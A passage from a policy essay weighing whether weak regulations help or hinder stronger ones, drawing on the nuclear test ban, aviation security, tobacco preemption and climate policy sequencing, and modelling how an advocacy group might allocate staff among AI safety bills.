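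The partial treaty could still have delayed a later agreement. The three governments did not resume negotiations on a complete ban until October 1977, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. By then, parents had much less reason to worry about radioactive milk, so the treaty may have removed the pressure that had pushed governments to negotiate. The dispute over inspections could equally explain the fourteen-year gap. To tell these explanations apart, a historian would need evidence such as records from the late 1960s showing that officials thought a complete ban was achievable but saw no public demand for it.

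Later failures to ban all nuclear tests had separate causes. Talks on a comprehensive treaty collapsed after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and in 1982 the United States refused to restart them. Countries signed a comprehensive treaty in 1996, 33 years after the partial one. It has not entered into force because several of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so.

Some also defend the partial ban as a stepping stone to other agreements. The Nuclear Museum says it began a new era of cooperation, which included the 1968 treaty to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. It cites the historian Richard Rhodes, who considers these the two treaties that did most to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. But both followed the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the superpowers came close to nuclear war. That scare might have led them to sign the second treaty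 even without the first.

The partial ban protected people from fallout, and the stronger alternative was not available in 1963. A government could therefore have been right to sign the treaty whatever it expected to happen next. Salib made the same kind of argument for New York's RAISE Act.

### Cockpit doors and air marshals

After the hijackings of September 11, 2001, the United States made airlines fit hardened cockpit doors. It also expanded its force of air marshals, armed officers who fly among passengers, from 33 to several thousand. In *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, Stewart and Mueller estimated what each measure cost per life saved. They assumed that without the new precautions, an attack as deadly as the one in 2001 would happen every ten years, killing an average of 300 people a year.

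| | Hardened doors | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $40 million | $900 million |
| Assumed cut in the risk | 16.67 percent | 1.67 percent |
| Lives saved per year | 50 | 5 |
| Cost per life saved | $800,000 | $180 million |

Hardened cockpit doors save ten times as many lives as air marshals for less than a twentieth of the money, which makes them 225 times as cost-effective. American regulators usually accept a cost of $1 million to $10 million per life saved, so the doors are well worth the money and the marshals are far too expensive.

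Stewart and Mueller assumed these risk reductions rather than measuring them. They assumed that precautions before boarding, such as intelligence work and passenger screening, would stop half of the attacks. They divided the other half equally among the doors, resistance by passengers and crew, and air marshals. Marshals would be on only about a tenth of the flights that terrorists tried to hijack, so Stewart and Mueller credited them with a tenth of their share.

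The ranking stays the same under large changes in the assumptions. The doors would still cost less than $10 million per life saved if they cut the risk by only 1.33 percent, while the marshals would cost $30 million per life saved even if they were the only precaution that worked. The assumed 300 deaths a year may be far too many, but a lower figure would raise both costs by the same proportion, so the doors would still be 225 times as cost-effective.

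In *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, Stewart and Mueller (2013) calculated how often terrorist attacks would otherwise have to succeed for each measure to be worth its cost. This time they included economic losses and set the total cost of a successful attack at $50 billion. Air marshals were worth their cost only if more than two attacks a year would otherwise succeed. A second barrier, which protects the cockpit while the main door is open, was worth its cost if one attack every 200 years would otherwise succeed.

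They also examined a plan to install the barriers, double the budget for armed pilots and cut spending on marshals by three quarters. Keeping the marshals at full strength under that plan would cost another $900 million a year and stop only about 0.1 percent more of the hijackings. A later book by the pair put the marshals' total effect at 0.2 percent, according to the Mershon Center at Ohio State University, where Mueller works. That is about an eighth of their first estimate, so the absolute figures are unreliable, though the ranking of the two measures has not changed.

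No terrorist had repeated the 2001 attack when Stewart and Mueller wrote, but this isn't evidence that either measure worked. Passengers on the fourth plane fought the hijackers that same morning, after hearing about the others, and passengers today would assume that a hijacker meant to kill them. Their resistance costs the government nothing. The marshals had arrested 59 people, none for terrorism, but they may still have deterred someone.

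Air marshals also did not crowd out reinforced cockpit doors, since airlines had to fit the doors by April 2003, while the marshal programme was growing. But Congress could probably have saved many more lives by spending the marshals' budget elsewhere.

### Why famous cases can't give a rate

If we collected a few dozen stories like these and counted how often a weak measure led to a strong one, the answer would depend heavily on which stories people remember. Suppose strong measures followed 20 out of 100 weak ones. Historians might write about half of the 20, because they make good stories, but only one in twenty of the other 80. A reader would then find 14 cases, 10 of which ended in a strong measure, and conclude that weak measures lead to strong ones 71 percent of the time, when the true figure is 20 percent.

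Advocates can also pick cases that suit their argument, and cases picked this way don't show what usually happens. Someone who favours light AI laws can accurately cite the Montreal Protocol, and someone who opposes them can just as accurately cite cigarette labels.

Even three cases chosen at random would be almost useless for estimating how often small measures crowd out larger ones. If one of the three showed crowding out, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent.

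Many cases don't fit neatly under either heading. *Origins in the USA in the 1980s of the warning* describes one involving snuff and chewing tobacco. Massachusetts required a health warning on snuff in 1985, and by January 1986, 26 states had passed laws requiring warnings on such products. These laws put pressure on Congress to act, but they also gave the industry a reason to negotiate a federal warning that would override the states' versions. The state laws helped bring about a national rule, which then stopped the states from going further.

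A fair sample would have to start with problems that researchers chose without knowing how each one turned out, such as every hazard on which Congress held hearings over a certain period. It would include problems on which Congress passed no weak law, as a comparison group. The researchers would decide beforehand what counted as a strong measure and follow every problem for the same number of years. They would also have to record disasters, elections and changes in public concern, because any of these might have produced both the weak law and the strong one.

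If strong laws followed in 30 percent of cases without a weak law and 20 percent of cases with one, researchers would need about 290 cases in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. In the earlier example, the weak law was harmful even if it lowered the chance of a strong law by only 3.4 percentage points. Detecting a drop that small would take about 2,750 cases in each group, and there probably haven't been that many comparable cases.

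American states are closer to a fair sample. Tobacco companies found city councils harder to influence than state legislatures, so they lobbied states to forbid local smoking rules stricter than the state's own. Many of the resulting state laws combined this ban with weak statewide restrictions. *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* (Mowery, Babb and colleagues, 2012) compared the 18 states that limited local rules this way at the end of 2001 with the rest of the country.

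States with such limits had an average of 34.8 local smoking ordinances, compared with 80.8 elsewhere. The numbers varied so much from state to state that the difference could be due to chance, so it is not strong evidence that the state laws blocked local ones. Mowery and colleagues' averages imply that they counted California, which had 706 ordinances, among the states without limits. *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control*, which covers 1999 to 2021, puts California among the states that limited local workplace rules throughout that period. Moving California to that group would reverse the difference, giving the states with limits an average of about 70 ordinances and the others about 61.

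Mowery and colleagues also found that smokers in states that limited local smoking rules were less likely to support smoke-free places, after allowing for differences in taxes, region and spending on tobacco control. They suggest that people come to accept such rules by debating them and living under them. But a state where smokers already disliked restrictions might have been more willing to forbid local ones.

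Following the same state over time avoids some of this difficulty. Two localities in Iowa and 21 in Louisiana passed smoke-free workplace laws, all of them after their state lifted its limits. We would expect this if the limits had been holding them back, but attitudes to smoking were also changing, which could have led to both the local laws and the lifting of the limits. In Washington state, 13 localities passed such laws while the state's limits were still in place. By the end of 2011, nine states had repealed at least some of their limits, several of them while passing a statewide smoke-free law. In those states, the weak law had delayed stronger rules but had not prevented them.

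## Deciding how much effort a measure deserves

The historical record doesn't reliably show how often weak laws lead to strong ones, so an advocacy group has to rely on uncertain estimates when it decides how much staff time, money and political favour to put into a measure. It can support a bill without putting everything behind it. Endorsing a bill, helping to draft it and campaigning for it take very different amounts of these resources.

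### An endorsement, a draft or a campaign

An advocacy group with ten staff has about 2,200 working days a year. Reading a bill closely and publishing a letter of support might take three days, or about 0.1 percent of that time. Lending a lawyer to the bill's drafters for three months would take about 2.5 percent, and a campaign that occupied four people for a year would take 40 percent. The campaign would also use up favours, because a committee chair who meets the group about one bill may not meet it about another that session.

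An endorsement is therefore worth making even if it achieves very little. The weak law in the earlier worked example would lower the risk of a catastrophe by about 0.04 percentage points, which easily justifies writing a letter. It justifies spending 40 percent of the group's year only if those four people have nothing better to work on.

A bill's sponsor may also accept an amendment in exchange for a respected safety group's endorsement, so a group that endorses the first draft unconditionally gives up some bargaining power.

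Of the three, drafting help often achieves the most for the effort, because a few words can make a law fail. If the legislature had accepted one more line in SB 53 about break-ins at outside organisations, the hack of Hugging Face could have been reportable. Legislators also copy each other, as federal drafters did with SB 53's transparency section, so a good clause can end up in several laws. A group can also help improve a bill it would never endorse, for example by helping to remove a preemption clause.

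### Where the effort should go

In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, Dickens says that weak rules are good but strong ones are much better. He is glad when other people campaign for weak rules, such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, that don't displace a rival bill, but he would put any extra effort into strong ones.

The most rigorous research Dickens found relevant to whether weak laws lead to strong ones was a 1983 meta-analysis of the foot-in-the-door effect, which had mixed results, some of them in the wrong direction. He admits that his arguments are far from definitive, and thinks that what people in policy jobs work on will depend mostly on their situation. For example, a state legislator's aide may be able to improve a transparency bill next week but have no influence over a treaty.

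Salib makes the best case for accepting a light law. Although he is sceptical of AI regulation in general, he argues that critics should reject a targeted safety law only if they can describe a better one and have reason to expect Congress to pass it. Every law has some vague terms and limited money for enforcement, so these faults can't justify rejecting a particular one. Delay is also risky, because language models went from being useless curiosities to programming at an elite level in about four years. And if states later pass a tangle of bad laws, Congress can still override them.

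When Salib wrote in June 2025, he expected no federal action on AI safety any time soon. Critics of light laws can now point to the FRONTIER Act, which meets his first condition. The bill has barely advanced, so whether it meets the second is doubtful. His argument still works against someone holding out for a perfect bill, but it doesn't justify a light federal bill that would override stronger state laws.

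In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should prepare to regulate AI before they decide what to require. They assume that AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within ten years, and that nobody knows what form its dangers will take. They also assume that governments will eventually have to oversee AI, and that building the capacity will take years. They therefore recommend that governments collect information from companies, protect whistleblowers, hire experts and test models, but avoid heavy rules for now. Audits would follow once reporting rules were in place.

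Some of these measures require very little work. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send the Commerce Department one email every few months. They think people who want strict rules or a treaty should also support such measures, because these are much easier to pass.

The radical part of their proposal is that governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money and political capital on preparation, because even a 5 percent chance of making the transition go better would justify the spending. That may be right for a government, but it is little help to a group with ten staff. A 5 percent chance of success would equally justify a campaign for a blocking power, so the group can't use this argument to choose between preparation and the campaign.

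Winter and Bullock also chose not to propose a large expansion of emergency powers, because governments could abuse them. That fear is reasonable, but a well-informed agency without adequate powers may have to improvise in a crisis, as the Commerce Department did when it used export controls against Fable 5.

Some people think that AI is advancing too quickly for gradual steps. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei wrote that another year or two of the current trend would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and that Congress can take several years to act. A reader commenting on a post by the AI Futures Project estimated that a bill takes four to six years to become an enforceable rule. The project's own model forecasts that AI will be able to automate coding by June 2028. If a strong law takes that long, waiting for a weak law to prepare the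 way could delay the strong one until far too late.

This is a serious objection to any plan with several stages, but it also applies to going straight for a strong law. A blocking power that takes five years to become enforceable won't stop a danger that arrives in two. Other readers replied that Congress can pass an emergency bill in days, and one concluded that someone should draft the text now.

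In *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, Brundage takes short timelines seriously but still supports gradual steps. He complains that SB 53 lets a company publish a worthless safety policy and that the RAISE Act will only require "detailed garbage", yet he recommends state laws that build on both. He would also concentrate the few qualified auditors on the few dozen most capable companies and a narrow set of risks.

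Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, wants advocates to leave the main argument, over superintelligence, until human-level AI is in wide use, when he expects the public to care much more. Until then, they would try to influence the conditions for that argument. This works only if there is enough time to pass a law between the wide use of human-level AI and the arrival of superintelligence. *AI 2040* aims to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios in *First look* (2026). If it takes only a year, Leicht's advocates would have to pass a law very quickly.

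These views differ partly because they concern different people's effort, so someone could sensibly take all three pieces of advice. Salib is advising people who might oppose a bill, Winter and Bullock are advising governments with large budgets, and Dickens is considering how an advocate should spend the next hour.

### What makes a measure a stepping stone

Even if passing a weak law doesn't change politicians' attitudes, it can create conditions that a strong law needs. Climate policy researchers call this sequencing. *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) examines how Germany and California tightened their climate rules over time and describes four barriers that early policies can lower: high costs, opposition from groups that benefit from the status quo, weak institutions, and the fear that other places will do nothing.

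Germany's environment ministry, founded after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, at first knew little about energy policy. Its staff learned from a 1991 law supporting renewable power and used that experience to design its successor in 2000. The new law also benefited manufacturers and investors, who became strong political supporters of it. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) recommends building such support early, because climate policy starts with powerful opponents and no strong interest groups in favour.

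But the supporters of one step may oppose the next. Pahle and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that Germany's renewable energy companies resist stricter carbon pricing because it would replace their subsidies. AI auditors could behave the same way. Firms that depend on yearly audits for income would defend an audit law but might fight a government inspectorate that took over their work.

In *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022) studied large emitters that had adopted a national carbon price. These countries adopted the price only after almost every other kind of climate policy, and took between 5 and 18 years on average to do so. Countries that already had more policies also tended to set a higher price.

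That fits the idea of stepping stones, but a government planning a carbon price may also pass easier measures first to prepare for it. The evidence for the sequence covers only countries that completed it. Some of the roughly 150 countries with no national carbon price at the end of 2020 may have stopped at the easier measures.

The psychologist Karl Weick gave a different reason for starting small. In *Small Wins* (1984), he argued that huge problems overwhelm people, while a series of concrete, completed successes attracts allies and lowers resistance to later proposals. One of his examples is William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who set aside his mandate to clean up everything. On the agency's first day, he announced lawsuits against five major cities for water pollution under an obscure 80-year-old law. The quick progress that followed began a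 long series of successes.

Weick also warned that small wins rarely lead straight to a chosen goal, because each one changes the situation. An advocate therefore can't plan ten victories in order, but can ask whether the first would be useful in several futures. Ruckelshaus's lawsuits were useful in this way because they gave a new agency a reputation for enforcing the law. Another of Weick's examples is more doubtful. The organiser Saul Alinsky had a demoralised neighbourhood group picket for infant medical care that he knew they could have had by asking. The victory energised the group, but the picket got the children no better care than a request would have.

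Pahle and colleagues say that anyone who claims one policy led to another must identify the barrier, explain how the first policy helped overcome it, and show that a stricter policy followed as a result. This suggests testing a new proposal by whether it would create an authority, a body of data, a skilled agency or a constituency that the strong measure needs, and whether it would do so soon enough. The table applies the first half of this test to some AI measures, with a power to block models as the strong measure.

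| Measure | What it creates | Would a blocking power need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing of models | Skilled testers and data on what models can do | Yes, because officials must know which models to block |
| Yearly outside audits | Experienced auditors, and firms with an interest in keeping the law | Yes, if the government can see the findings |
| Incident reporting | An office that receives reports, and a record of failures | Yes, if the definition covers the incidents that matter |
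| Publishing safety frameworks | Public promises that officials can compare with conduct | Only a little |
| Chatbot disclosure | Notices to users | No |

How much effort a measure deserves can depend on timing. If California's legislature passes the November recommendations in 2027, a much stronger law could take effect two years after SB 53 did, which is very fast compared with carbon pricing. Illinois will publish its first summary of incidents in 2029, so that summary is a weak reason to support the Illinois law for anyone who expects the greatest danger before then.

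### Ten people and three projects

Suppose the ten-person group can work on three projects. The first is a transparency bill that would lower the risk by 0.04 percentage points. The second is a bill that would lower the risk by 1.3 points by letting officials block models. The third is drafting the text of a blocking power so that it is ready for the next policy window. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, recommends preparing such blueprints while also making whatever progress is possible now and trying to raise political interest.

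The staff guess what two people could achieve on each project in a year. On the transparency bill, the pair would raise the chance of passage by 10 percentage points, which would cut risk by 0.10 × 0.04, or 0.004 points. On the blocking bill, they would raise it by only a quarter of a percentage point, which would cut risk by 0.0025 × 1.3, or about 0.0033 points. The prepared text matters only if a window opens, and the staff think the chance of that is 25 percent. Good text would then raise a blocking law's chance of passage by 2 percentage points, so the expected cut in risk is 0.25 × 0.02 × 1.3, or 0.0065 points.

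A second pair of people would add less than the first, and a third pair would add even less. The table gives the staff's guesses in thousandths of a percentage point of risk.

| | Transparency bill | Blocking bill | Prepared text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 4.0 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Second pair | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Third pair | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Assigning two pairs of people to the prepared text, two to the blocking bill and one to the transparency bill lowers the expected risk the most, by about 19 thousandths of a point. Putting all ten people on one project would lower it by about 12 thousandths at most, even if that project were the prepared text.

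New information can change the best split:

| What the staff learn | Transparency bill | Blocking bill | Prepared text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 2 people | 4 people | 4 people |
| The transparency bill will almost certainly pass anyway | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| A window has only a 5 percent chance of opening | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| The transparency law is a stepping stone, which doubles its value | 2 | 4 | 4 |
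| The transparency law is a stepping stone, which triples its value | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| A key committee chair will meet the group about only one of the bills | 0 | 6 | 4 |

Doubling the transparency law's value leaves the split unchanged, because a second pair on that bill would still achieve slightly less than the second pair on the blocking bill. Shorter timelines wouldn't change the split either if they reduced the value of all three projects by the same proportion, but they matter when one project takes longer than the others to have an effect.

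If the transparency bill contained a preemption clause that lowered the blocking law's chance of passing by more than the break-even amount, enacting the bill would do harm. The two people working on it should then try to get the clause removed and withdraw the group's support if they fail.

The group also has to count other organisations' staff. If another group already has six people writing text for the next window, two more would probably add less than the first two did, and would achieve more on one of the bills. The staff should find out what everyone else is doing before they argue over the numbers.

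### Signs that a choice has gone wrong

A group that measures its success in bills passed will tend to work on whatever passes easily. By that standard, the deepfake laws of 2025 were a far bigger achievement than the Illinois audit law, even for a group that cares mainly about catastrophe. The group would learn more by checking whether anyone has used a law, for instance whether an official read an incident report and then made a company change something.

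Another bad sign is a first step with no named second step. A group should be able to say what the next law would require, who might sponsor it and what it would use from the first. Amodei says that Anthropic supported transparency laws so that the evidence could shape more precise rules later, and in June he named mandatory outside testing and a power to block models as the next step. Naming it was not enough, because the draft bill that his staff later circulated would have made the blocking power very hard to use.

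Groups should also revise their estimates when they learn new facts. Anyone who estimated SB 53's effect in 2025 had reason to lower the figure when California said that the Hugging Face hack was not reportable, and again when Kaplan disclosed how many Claude models fell below the compute threshold. The state's first summary of incidents could raise or lower the estimate. A group that keeps the same figure throughout probably isn't using it to make decisions.

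Groups that promote a weak law should say publicly that it is weak. In a letter supporting a transparency bill, they could explain that officials would learn about some dangerous incidents under the bill, that it can't stop a dangerous model, and that they also want a law that can. The climate experiments suggest that the bill would lose little support as a result. Opponents may quote the admission, but so may people who want something stronger, as ARI did with Newsom's remark about SB 53.
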